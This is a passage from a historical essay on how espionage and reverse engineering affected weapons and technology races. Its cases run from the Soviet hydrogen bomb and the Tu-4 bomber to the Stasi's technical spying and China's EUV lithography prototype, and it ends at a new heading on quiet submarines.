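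Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union little or no time in finding the two-stage idea itself, and the Soviet mistakes seem even better evidence of this. A well-placed spy in the American programme after 1950 could have reported that the Super had failed, but the Soviet Union kept working on the Tube. In November 1953 its government ordered a more powerful single-stage bomb, another poor choice. People copying a stolen design probably would not have written the half-right memo of January 1954.

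### What the fallout revealed

Hirsch and Mathews proposed instead that the Soviets learned the key idea from the radioactive debris that Mike scattered around the world. Bethe told them that competent scientists could have worked it out from the debris, and that three years was about the right time for the Soviet Union to do that analysis and build a bomb. He added that he couldn't prove it. Some officials had worried about this before the test. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, urged the government to postpone Mike, and Oppenheimer later said of the Soviets, "We thought that they would get a lot of information out of it."

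Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reported that Mark doubted Soviet scientists could have learned the secret from debris. A top-secret Soviet report, *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), supports him. It describes the team's work from March to June 1954 as the first comprehensive Soviet study of such debris. Their colleagues had detected only a faint trace of Mike, months after the explosion. In 1954 aircraft over the Soviet Union detected nothing unusual until 20 March, and the best samples came from flights over China. The team analysed the samples and wrongly concluded that the American bombs were similar to the Sloika.

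The American tests did reveal that a much better bomb was possible. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought the Soviet Union would very probably have built its bomb "very much later" without them. Goncharov's account of Bravo suggests that York was right, though nobody can say how much later.

Fallout may have been more useful to Britain. Bethe recalled that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The United States had supplied the debris because it wanted their opinion. If the story is true, it accidentally gave its ally the secret.

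### Six pages lost on a train

The best-known American lapse came two months after Mike. Congressional staff who thought Oppenheimer and others had delayed the hydrogen bomb were compiling a secret history to prove it, and they sent Wheeler a six-page extract on the breakthrough to check. On 6 January 1953 he took it on an overnight train to Washington, read it in his berth and went to sleep.

In the morning Wheeler took the envelope into a toilet stall and left it there. When someone else went in, he climbed on a washstand and watched through a grate until he could get it back. Later he found that the six pages were missing from the envelope. FBI agents took the carriage apart, questioned everyone they could find and discussed walking the whole railway line, but they never found the pages. Their best guess was that Wheeler had not put them back after reading them and that someone had thrown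 them out with the rubbish.

The pages have not turned up in any foreign archive. Wellerstein notes that a spy would probably also have taken the other secret document in the same envelope. The Soviet government also ordered a bigger Sloika ten months later, which it would be unlikely to have done if it had read the six pages.

The political damage was greater. The committee dismissed William Borden, the staff chief responsible for the history. Wheeler got a reprimand because officials considered him too valuable to lose. Borden then wrote to the FBI accusing Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, which led to the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance.

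### A hint to France and a magazine article

France had atomic bombs from 1960 but did not find the two-stage idea until 1967. In April that year Michel Carayol, a French weapons scientist, described it in a brief report, but his colleagues did not immediately adopt it. According to a French participant, the British weapons scientist Sir William Cook passed on enough information later that year to confirm that Carayol was right. If so, the French learned from him which of their own ideas to believe, and they tested a hydrogen bomb within a year.

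In March 1979 the US government sued to stop The Progressive, a small magazine, from publishing an article that explained the idea. The article's author, freelance journalist Howard Morland, said he had worked from public information, but this gave him little protection because the Atomic Energy Act also covers private work. The judge blocked publication, which American courts have rarely done, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

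In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped its case the next day. The Progressive ran Morland's article in November. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that officials suspected sympathetic scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers. The episode is therefore imperfect evidence of what an outsider could work out alone.

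By then the idea was 28 years old, and American officials had kept it from their own public far longer than from the Soviet Union. Wellerstein notes that it has since appeared in children's textbooks. Yet only two more states, India in 1998 and North Korea in 2017, have announced hydrogen bomb tests, and many foreign experts doubt the Indian claim. Most countries have never tried to build a hydrogen bomb, so the small number of tests is only weak evidence of how hard it is to build one.

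### Whether the idea or the industry set the pace

The timing of the Soviet hydrogen bomb depended mainly on when Soviet physicists found the idea. They found the two-stage principle about three years after Teller and Ulam did. Both countries then took roughly 20 months to go from the idea to a test, so the American lead stayed at about three years. The Soviet Union had needed nearly four years to put the plutonium bomb design to use, but by 1954 it had a nuclear industry and, from its work on the Sloika, much of the fusion fuel and expertise it needed.

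China's 14.6-year lag was mostly industrial, since twelve of those years had passed before it had an atomic bomb. It had begun hydrogen bomb research in 1961, three years before its first atomic test, and then moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than any other state. Bethe called China's speed "a puzzle to which I have no solution".

France built an atomic bomb more than four years before China did, but its hydrogen bomb came 14 months after China's. French scientists lacked the idea for it until 1967, but they had also had little support from their government. If the government had cared more, it might have put enough good physicists on the problem to find the idea sooner.

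The priority leaders gave the hydrogen bomb mattered in Moscow as well. Soviet officials had put off a decision on it since mid-1949, despite all the information Fuchs had given them. They ordered its development on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman publicly announced that the United States would pursue one.

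## Soviet copying of Western aircraft and missiles

Spies gave Moscow drawings and descriptions of the atomic bomb but not the bomb itself, whereas Soviet engineers sometimes had a Western aircraft or missile they could take apart. Historians can date three of the resulting copies fairly well.

| Western original | When the Soviets first had one | Soviet copy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber, first flight September 1942 | July 1944 | Tu-4, first flight May 1947 | 4.7 years |
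| Rolls-Royce Nene jet engine, first run October 1944 | 1946–47 | Copies in the first MiG-15 fighters, about 1948 | About 4 years |
| Sidewinder missile, first production 1955 | After September 1958 | K-13, limited service 1960 | About 5 years |

### The Tu-4 bomber

Stalin asked the United States three times for heavy bombers under Lend-Lease, and Washington refused each time. In 1944, three B-29s in trouble after raids on Japanese targets landed near Vladivostok, the first of them on 29 July. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, eventually let the crews slip out through Iran but kept the aircraft. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Soviet intelligence had manuals, photographs and stolen technical papers on the B-29 before the first one landed.

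In June 1945, Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev, a designer he had jailed in the 1930s, to build an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. He also cancelled Tupolev's own long-range bomber. Tupolev thought his design could beat the B-29, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes it as behind schedule and short of essential bombing and navigation equipment.

Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept the second as a reference and left the third for test flights. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen produced 40,000 drawings. Tupolev spread the work over 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'* reports that people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and that they finished the design in the first year and built aircraft in the second.

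Materials caused much of the trouble. The B-29's aluminium skin was usually a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills, which worked in metric sizes, could not roll it. Thicker sheet throughout would have made the bomber too heavy and thinner sheet would have weakened it, so the engineers worked out how strong each part had to be and used sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The Tu-4 was only about 1% heavier than the B-29. Chemists also had to work out what the American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were made of. Soviet industry could not make large enough tyres, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

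Stalin wanted no changes because one change would force others. Tupolev still made some where Soviet industry had a good substitute. He used a Soviet engine descended from American designs that the Soviet Union had built under licence for years, and replaced the machine guns with cannon. He copied unimportant details more strictly, including a repair patch on the fuselage and the colour of the interior paint. Leonid Kerber, an engineer on the project, later explained that copying these details protected the team from the secret police, who might have treated any visible difference as disobedience.

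The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. When three appeared at a Moscow air show that August, Western observers thought they were the missing B-29s until a passenger version also flew past. The early aircraft suffered propeller failures and engine fires, as the B-29 had. The Soviet Union eventually built about 850.

Historians seldom estimate how much time the copying saved. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered nuclear weapons "for many years". That may be too strong, since Tupolev was working on another bomber in 1945. His jet bomber, the Tu-16, entered service in 1954, about five years after the Tu-4 became fully operational. Two to five years seems a reasonable estimate of the time saved, though the Tu-16 might have come later if Soviet factories had not first learned to build the Tu-4.

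### The engine that Britain sold

Moscow was able to buy Nene jet engines from Britain instead of stealing them. In the spring of 1946 it ordered 20 Nene and Derwent engines. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the British government was deep in debt and wanted Soviet timber. The Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce expected to stay well ahead of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be producing copies in three to five years, and burst out at one meeting, "How mad we are!" Britain sold the Soviets 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents.

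In December 1946 a Soviet delegation also toured seven British manufacturers, according to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, an account on an aviation website. The delegation included the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist, who was probably there to learn about the alloys.

Soviet technicians put copies of the Nene into the first MiG-15s 18 months after the first engines arrived, half the shortest time Bevin had feared. They had some practice from copying German jet engines since the war. They also improved the Nene, and in 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet version was "superior to any jet engine we have today".

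Buying the Nene probably saved the Soviet Union a few years. In May 1954 it displayed a large bomber with powerful engines of a more advanced type. American officials had feared it would get such engines by copying another British one, but Soviet designers had developed them. They could therefore have built a good engine without the Nene, but perhaps not before the Korean War began in 1950. By then the Soviet Union had hundreds of MiG-15s. These fighters outclassed most American aircraft in Korea and shot down enough B-29s to help convince Soviet commanders that the Tu-4 was obsolete.

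### The missile that did not explode

On 24 September 1958, Taiwanese pilots became the first to use the Sidewinder, a small heat-seeking missile, in combat. Within days one of them hit a Chinese MiG-17 with a missile that failed to explode, and the pilot flew home with it stuck in his aircraft. China handed a captured missile to the Soviet Union after some persuasion.

The Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, five years after the Sidewinder was first produced. The American lead would be longer if counted from the first successful tests. NATO engineers who later examined captured K-13s found that they could swap parts between the two missiles and both would still work. The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* notes that the copies had serious shortcomings, as the early Sidewinders did.

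The missile's design may also have leaked earlier. Ron Westrum, who wrote a history of the Sidewinder, says that Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for Moscow, supplied the plans. The known Soviet accounts mention only the missile from China.

There is no good estimate of the time saved, but the engineers learned more than how to build one missile. EurAsian Times quotes one of them, Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, who called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology".

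### Shopping lists and Line X

By the 1970s Soviet designers could order the Western technology they wanted through the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian), which coordinated weapons development across the defence ministries. They no longer had to depend on foreign aircraft landing in Soviet territory by chance.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the Soviet Union organised this collection. Design bureaus in 12 industries asked for particular Western machines or documents. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) turned the requests into a list, set a spending limit for each item and assigned it to a collector, usually the KGB, the GRU or an East European intelligence service. In one list, the VPK budgeted more than 1.25 million roubles for an American torpedo and more than 50,000 for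 a radio from a U-2 spy plane. Afterwards the ministries reported how much money and time each item had saved them.

The KGB did its share of the work through Directorate T, which it set up in 1970 and whose officers abroad were called Line X. *The Farewell Dossier* reports that about a third of a 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation to the United States were known or suspected intelligence officers. A Soviet visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Weiss, who wrote the paper, was a White House official who had long suspected an organised campaign but could not persuade the intelligence agencies to look for one.

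Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated what Directorate T collected, supplied the proof. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) recounts that when he was serving in Paris earlier in his career, a Frenchman with links to French counterintelligence helped him cover up an incident. In 1981 Vetrov began passing documents to the French, who code-named him Farewell. He supplied about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers, and President Mitterrand offered the material to President Reagan that July.

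Western governments used Vetrov's information to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss also proposed giving Line X the technology it was looking for, but with hidden faults. He writes that doctored computer chips reached Soviet military equipment, that faulty turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that the Soviets never discovered the operation. His account of its success calls for some caution because the idea was his own. Vetrov was already in prison for killing a fellow officer when the expulsions took place. Investigators then uncovered his spying, and by Weiss's account the Soviet Union executed him in 1983.

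Weiss says Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requests, while according to the 1985 report the whole VPK programme met about one-third each year. Both could be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If the programme met a third of the remaining requests each year, it would have met about 70% of the original ones after three years.

### How much the ministries claimed to have saved

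The 1985 report listed no author, and the Pentagon recorded the Office of the Secretary of Defense as its source. The CIA probably wrote it. Robert M. Gates, then a senior CIA official, sent someone a copy and told them that "you may find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

Its figures are large:

- Soviet agencies acquired about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year. About 90% of the documents were unclassified.
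- More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited in the early 1980s.
- The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980.
- Papers on the American F-18 fighter saved about five years in developing a new radar for Soviet fighters, along with more than a thousand man-years of work.

The savings figures came from Soviet ministries, whose managers had reasons to exaggerate. The report says the figures "may be biased" but describes them as conservative overall. American officials also had a reason to favor high figures, because they wanted tighter export controls. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* quotes Senator William Armstrong complaining that the American economy was "financing two military budgets", its own and much of the Soviet Union's.

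It is also unclear what counted as a benefit. The report says virtually every Soviet military research project benefited, yet the Soviets used only about 20% of the documents they collected. The industry that saved the most money made armour and optical equipment, and in armour the Soviet Union was already level with the West or ahead of it. Another paper, the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs*, says the Soviets had a "strong indigenous technology base" that could have supported much of their tactical weaponry without Western help.

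The figures also don't show whether the programme paid for itself. The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year, or 2.5 billion over five years, to save 1.4 billion. But it probably spent much less than it set aside, and the savings figure left out capital costs, so the programme could have produced either a net gain or a net loss.

The report's most important qualification, made in one sentence, is that Western technology made Soviet weapons more sophisticated, but the basic time needed to field them "remains about the same". The F-18 papers may well have saved five years of radar research without giving Soviet pilots the radar five years sooner. Designers seem to have used much of the time they saved to build better weapons.

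### What a similar shape proves

The Tu-144, a Soviet supersonic airliner, looked so much like the Anglo-French Concorde that Western newspapers called it "Concordski". The Soviet Union certainly spied on the project, and in 1965 the French authorities caught the head of the Soviet airline Aeroflot's Paris office with Concorde plans. But the Tu-144 flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde, so the West had no lead in first flights.

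Soviet designers said the two aircraft looked alike because both teams had faced the same aerodynamic problem and reached the same solution. That is plausible, since an airliner that must cruise at twice the speed of sound and still land on an ordinary runway needs a slender body and a roughly triangular wing. The wings and engines also differed a good deal. The Tu-144 had to burn extra fuel in its exhaust to stay supersonic, while Concorde did not. If the Soviet designers had Concorde's secrets, they did not manage to use the most valuable ones. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months, from November 1977.

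Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, made its only orbital flight, without a crew, in November 1988, seven and a half years after the American Shuttle first flew. The evidence of borrowing is better in this case. The 1985 report lists American documents, many of them unclassified, on the Shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and propulsion, and says they saved Soviet industry years of research and testing.

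Buran's designers acknowledged that they had studied the Shuttle, but said that a craft meant to do the same job would naturally have a similar shape. The designs also differed in a major way, because the Shuttle carried its own main engines while Buran was launched by a separate rocket, Energia, which could also launch other cargo. Weiss's claim that Buran was "a rejected NASA design" is hard to reconcile with this difference or with Buran's successful automatic landing.

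Details that physics does not require are much better evidence of copying than a similar shape. Two teams solving the same aerodynamic problem would not independently put the same repair patch on a bomber or make missile parts that fit each other's missiles. By that standard, the Tu-4 and the K-13 were copies, Buran was a Soviet design that borrowed heavily, and the Tu-144 was mostly its designers' own work.

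### What copying cost the Soviet Union

A state can copy a weapon only after a rival has built it, so the copy arrives late. The Tu-4 became fully operational around 1949, when jets were already replacing propeller aircraft, and the Soviet air force was dismantling the fleet by 1954. The K-13's designers had to keep trying to catch up with newer Sidewinders. Soviet agents stole another Sidewinder from a West German air base in 1967, but the improved K-13 of the 1970s was only roughly equal to an American version from the 1960s.

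Copying also meant accepting choices that others had made for different purposes. Boeing had designed the B-29 for the war against Japan, and the Soviet copy, the Tu-4, could reach New York or Chicago from Soviet bases only on a one-way flight. With Buran, Soviet leaders copied the decision to build a shuttle, largely because they feared that the American one had a military purpose, and then found little use for their own.

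A copier can avoid some of these disadvantages by continuing to develop the design, as the Soviets did with the Nene. Tupolev tried this with the Tu-4 and eventually built the Tu-85, a much larger bomber with nearly twice the range of the B-29. It first flew in January 1951, but the government cancelled it after two prototypes in favour of the Tu-95, which could fly as far and much faster.

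## Computer chips: copying a technology that keeps moving

The Soviet air force was scrapping its Tu-4 bombers about five years after they became fully operational, and computer chips go out of date even faster. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors, the tiny switches that computers calculate with. Since the 1960s, manufacturers have roughly doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so. At that rate, a four-year-old chip is two generations behind, whereas the plutonium bomb design of 1945 was still well worth having in 1949.

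Taking a chip apart, like taking apart a captured aircraft, reveals only part of what a rival needs to copy it. An engineer with a microscope can trace the circuit, but can't see how pure the materials were, which machines printed the pattern or why the first few thousand chips failed.

### "Copy it"

In about 1962 Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor expert, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51 in his luggage. It was one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, looked at it under his microscope and told his engineers to copy it. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes the story from the book *Chip War*.

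At about the same time, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev backed a new city for microelectronics, Zelenograd, near Moscow. One of the engineers behind it was Joel Barr, an American from Julius Rosenberg's spy ring who had fled to the Soviet bloc. According to Asia Times (2022), Zelenograd increasingly relied on other people's designs. When its engineers wanted to develop their own chip in the 1980s, their superiors told them instead to copy one that the United States used in aircraft radars.

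The Soviet collection system also targeted computers and chipmaking machines. Soviet engineers modeled their Ryad computers on IBM's 370, and they copied an American machine for testing memory chips, which saved them several hundred man-years of work. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

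All this left the Soviet Union several years behind. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment, put the American lead at four to six years in microprocessors (the chips that do a computer's calculations), three to five years in memory chips, and more than ten years in high-performance magnetic storage. These figures compare when each country first delivered an equivalent product. The analysts thought the lead would be at least several years longer if they also counted quantity and quality.

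The delay hardly changed over time. Intel introduced the first microprocessor in 1971, and the earliest Soviet one known to the CIA dated from 1976. Soviet copies of six later American processors came four to seven years after the originals. Another CIA paper, *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, reported that Western experts generally put the Soviet lag in information technology as a whole at five to ten years or more.

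In a more alarming public report in 1985, the Office of the Secretary of Defense said the Soviets had narrowed the Western lead, particularly in microelectronics. The CIA's secret paper of the same year acknowledged Soviet progress but said that faster advances in the West and Japan had "overwhelmed" it, and predicted that the gap would grow. The secret paper is the better guide because it listed chips and years, while the public report gave few dates.

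### Why the factories could not keep up

Soviet engineers adapted American chips to what their factories could make rather than copying them exactly, and they could also design their own processors. Manufacturing was harder for them than design. Many Soviet microprocessors used several chips to do the work of one, because the factories struggled to make a complicated processor on a single chip. The CIA noted that Western and Japanese firms did not do this with the most common type of circuit, because it was inefficient.

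The Soviet Union also made very few chips. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Low output made it harder for Soviet factories to improve, because they gained less production experience, which spies could not steal. Large American manufacturers said they owed much of their skill to high volume, which let them quickly find the steps that ruined the most chips.

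Buying a whole factory did not solve the problem either. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ordered a plant from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, an older way of storing computer data. The contract included enough documentation to build duplicates. The company handed over the finished plant in Yerevan, Armenia, in December 1976, the same year it stopped making that kind of memory itself. In its first 18 months the plant produced fewer than 8 million bits, under 5% of its rated capacity. The CIA's sources blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

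*Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of American export controls, found that the Soviet Union was bad at absorbing the technology it bought in the industries where it lagged and imported most of its foreign technology. The imports did not visibly improve its ability to innovate and in some cases seemed to weaken it.

Soviet secrecy made matters worse. The CIA described an "extraordinary compartmentalization of information", which led separate teams to repeat each other's work. Design institutes coordinated so poorly with factories that engineers sometimes had to redesign a product before the factories could make it.

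### Why a copier with a fixed delay never catches up

To see the problem with copying, suppose a leading country doubles the power of its best chip every two years, and a rival always needs six years to obtain each chip, copy it and start production.

| Year | Leader's best chip | Copier's best chip | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | – |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 times |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 8 times |
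| 10 | 32 | 4 | 8 times |
| 12 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |

From year 6 onwards, the copier improves at the same rate as the leader but stays six years behind, so in year 12 it is making the chip that led the world in year 6.

The copier's disadvantage depends on the delay and on how fast the technology moves. If the delay is d years and the leader doubles its performance every T years, the leader's best chip is always 2^(d/T) times as powerful as the copier's. With a doubling time of two years, spies who cut the delay from six years to five reduce the leader's advantage from 8 times to about 5.7 times. The copier keeps this gain only if its spies keep supplying secrets, since it must copy each new chip as quickly as the last.

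The copier can catch up if the leader slows down, or if the copier learns to shorten the delay with each generation. It can also stop copying and compete with its own designs. Japanese companies started with licensed American technology, and by the end of 1984 they were producing the same advanced memory chips as American companies, holding about 260,000 bits each. The CIA did not expect the Soviet Union to put such chips into production until the late 1980s, so a late start does not explain why it stayed behind.

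### What the Stasi's spying was worth to East Germany

East Germany left unusually good evidence about the value of stolen technology. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept an electronic database of scientific and technical information from its informants in the West, and by luck it survived the fall of the regime. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the database to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry. An earlier version (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the data and method in detail.

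The database covers 1968 to 1989 and lists 189,725 pieces of information from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while the most productive, code-named Froebel, sent 5,344 from the East German embassy in Washington. The Stasi recorded the date, source and some keywords for each item. The two economists sorted the 2,000 most common keywords by industry and used them to assign 151,627 items to one or more of 16 industries. About two-thirds of these items concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

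East German companies could order the technology they needed from the Stasi. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company with its own Stasi branch office, asked for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, which holds about a million bits. Informants delivered a sample in June 1988 and the technology for making the chip that September. American and Japanese companies had built prototypes by the end of 1984.

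To measure the benefit, Glitz and Meyersson used total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For output Y, capital K and number of workers L, they calculated productivity A as Y / (K^0.33 × L^0.67). They then asked whether the industries that received more stolen information over three years closed more of the gap with West Germany in the following three. In simplified form, their equation was:

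*change in gap = ρ × (stolen items ÷ East German output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × (starting gap) + industry and year effects*

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, so a negative ρ means stolen information helped East Germany catch up. In the 2017 version, ρ was −0.049, so an industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, a typical difference, narrowed its gap by 6.9 percentage points. The published version gives 7.3 points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022).

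This result could mislead if the Stasi had spied hardest on industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the information they would expect from informants already in place in 1970. They also looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both tests gave larger effects than the main analysis, though the differences were not statistically significant. They also found no sign that 18 other developed countries, which had received nothing from the Stasi, had caught up with West Germany in the same industries.

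Their main estimate is that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. West German industry was still nearly three times as productive in 1989, so the estimate implies that espionage raised East German productivity from roughly 30% of the West German level to roughly 35%. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at about 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi's foreign intelligence arm had an annual operating budget in the tens of millions of marks, so even a much smaller benefit would have repaid it many times over.

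In electronics, however, the gap widened despite the spying. West German productivity in that industry was about 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that espionage slowed this widening, and that without it the ratio would have reached 6.6.

A few very good items seem to have produced most of the benefit. The Stasi graded much of what it received, and put only 2.8% of the graded items in its top category. These had by far the largest estimated effect, while the economists detected no effect from items graded "average" or "valuable". Items graded as low value also seemed to help, so the grades may have been unreliable, or some of these results may be due to chance. Stolen information helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could understand and use it.

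### The effect on East Germany's own research

East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson conclude that espionage crowded out the country's own research, although they could measure research only through patents. A company that was copying a foreign chip may simply have had fewer new ideas to patent. The historian Kristie Macrakis went further and judged the Stasi's technical espionage a failure because the secrecy that suited spying was bad for science.

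The economists' figures support a milder verdict. They estimate that East Germany gained from spying overall, even after allowing for the extra research it would have done without spies. But the gain depended on a steady supply of technology from the West. When the Stasi collapsed, East German companies lost their main source of new technology and had to compete with Western firms that had spent decades doing their own research.

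The size of the benefit is less certain than the 13.3% figure suggests. The first 2017 version put it at 6.3 percentage points and a version two months later at 9.5%, according to BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*. These figures don't all measure quite the same thing, but the estimate clearly grew with revision. The East German economic data are also reconstructions, and they come from a planned economy that Western embargoes had cut off from ordinary trade. A country that can buy machines, license patents and send its students abroad might gain less from spying. The study also measures productivity, so it doesn't show how many years the Stasi saved on any particular chip.

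### The machine that only one company can make

China faces a similar problem today, but the hardest thing for it to copy is the machine that prints the chips. These machines use light to project a circuit pattern onto silicon, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has less than a tenth the wavelength of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used by the previous generation.

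Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. Inside each one, lasers hit drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light. Lenses would absorb this light, so the machine uses extremely smooth mirrors that the German company Zeiss takes months to make. A machine weighs up to 180 tons and costs around $250 million.

ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came only in 2019. ASML's lead has lasted partly because no single secret is enough to reproduce the machine. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) counts more than 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers to the company. Someone who stole ASML's secrets would still lack Zeiss's knowledge of mirrors, for example. ASML has also never sold an EUV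 machine to a customer in China, where engineers could have taken it apart, because the Dutch government has blocked such sales under American pressure.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

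The account rests mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Other outlets, including Semafor in *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), repeated Reuters' account without confirming it separately. But much of the detail is plausible, and some of it comes from public documents. Chinese government papers show the recruitment bonuses, and patent filings show that ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

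The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed an EUV light source and said that 90% of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that the light source was three to five years from mass production. Its output was 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use about 250 watts or more. China was still promoting its EUV progress as a breakthrough that month, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that the country was close to ASML.

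China has done better with the older DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had begun mass production of an advanced type, with deliveries to Chinese chipmakers planned for the same year. "Mass production" overstates the scale, since James gives the target as five machines a year, against 130 for ASML.

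Low and colleagues had forecast in June that China would produce DUV machines of this type on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s. The Shanghai machines suggest that this forecast may be too cautious, though they don't refute it, because five a year is hardly commercial scale.

The length of ASML's lead depends on which milestone is compared. China's first EUV prototype came about 24 years after ASML's. If China makes working chips in 2030, it will be 11 years behind the first commercial chips made with ASML's EUV machines. If Low and colleagues are right about when China will have commercial machines, the lead will be closer to 20 years. Making chips in 2030 would still mean that China had moved from prototype to chips much faster than ASML, which took 18 years. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China had the advantage of knowing that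 commercial EUV works. But ASML has been shipping a more precise generation of EUV machine since late 2023, so China would still be behind if it matched ASML's 2019 technology in 2030.

### Whether hired people carried what documents could not

According to Reuters' sources, copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers. Recruiters favoured Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, because they knew a great deal and had fewer professional ties. Signing bonuses started at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and recognised former ASML colleagues at the laboratory, who were also using aliases.

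ASML lets only selected employees see its EUV secrets, but this protects less when a rival can hire people from several departments and combine what they know. ASML can do little to stop this, because European privacy law limits how far it can track former staff and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to work in Beijing with government support.

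The prototype's strengths and weaknesses are consistent with the idea that the recruits' skills mattered. It can produce EUV light, a field in which China hired at least one of ASML's leading experts. It lags most in optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss, so ASML's engineers could not have brought the skill of making the mirrors. But the team also bought parts from old ASML machines, often through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Japan. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the progress came from the recruits.

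The laboratory is also trying to reduce its dependence on these veterans. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. The recordings could let others study some of what skilled people do with their hands, though they won't show how Zeiss polishes a mirror.

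## Quiet submarines: the Walker spy ring and the Toshiba machine tools

In 1983 and 1984 the Soviet Union imported eight Japanese machines that Western export rules barred it from buying, which were used to cut ship propellers. Some American officials blamed the machines for a new generation of Soviet submarines that the US Navy struggled to hear. Others blamed John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who had been selling secrets to Moscow since the late 1960s.

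### Why the quieter submarine has the advantage

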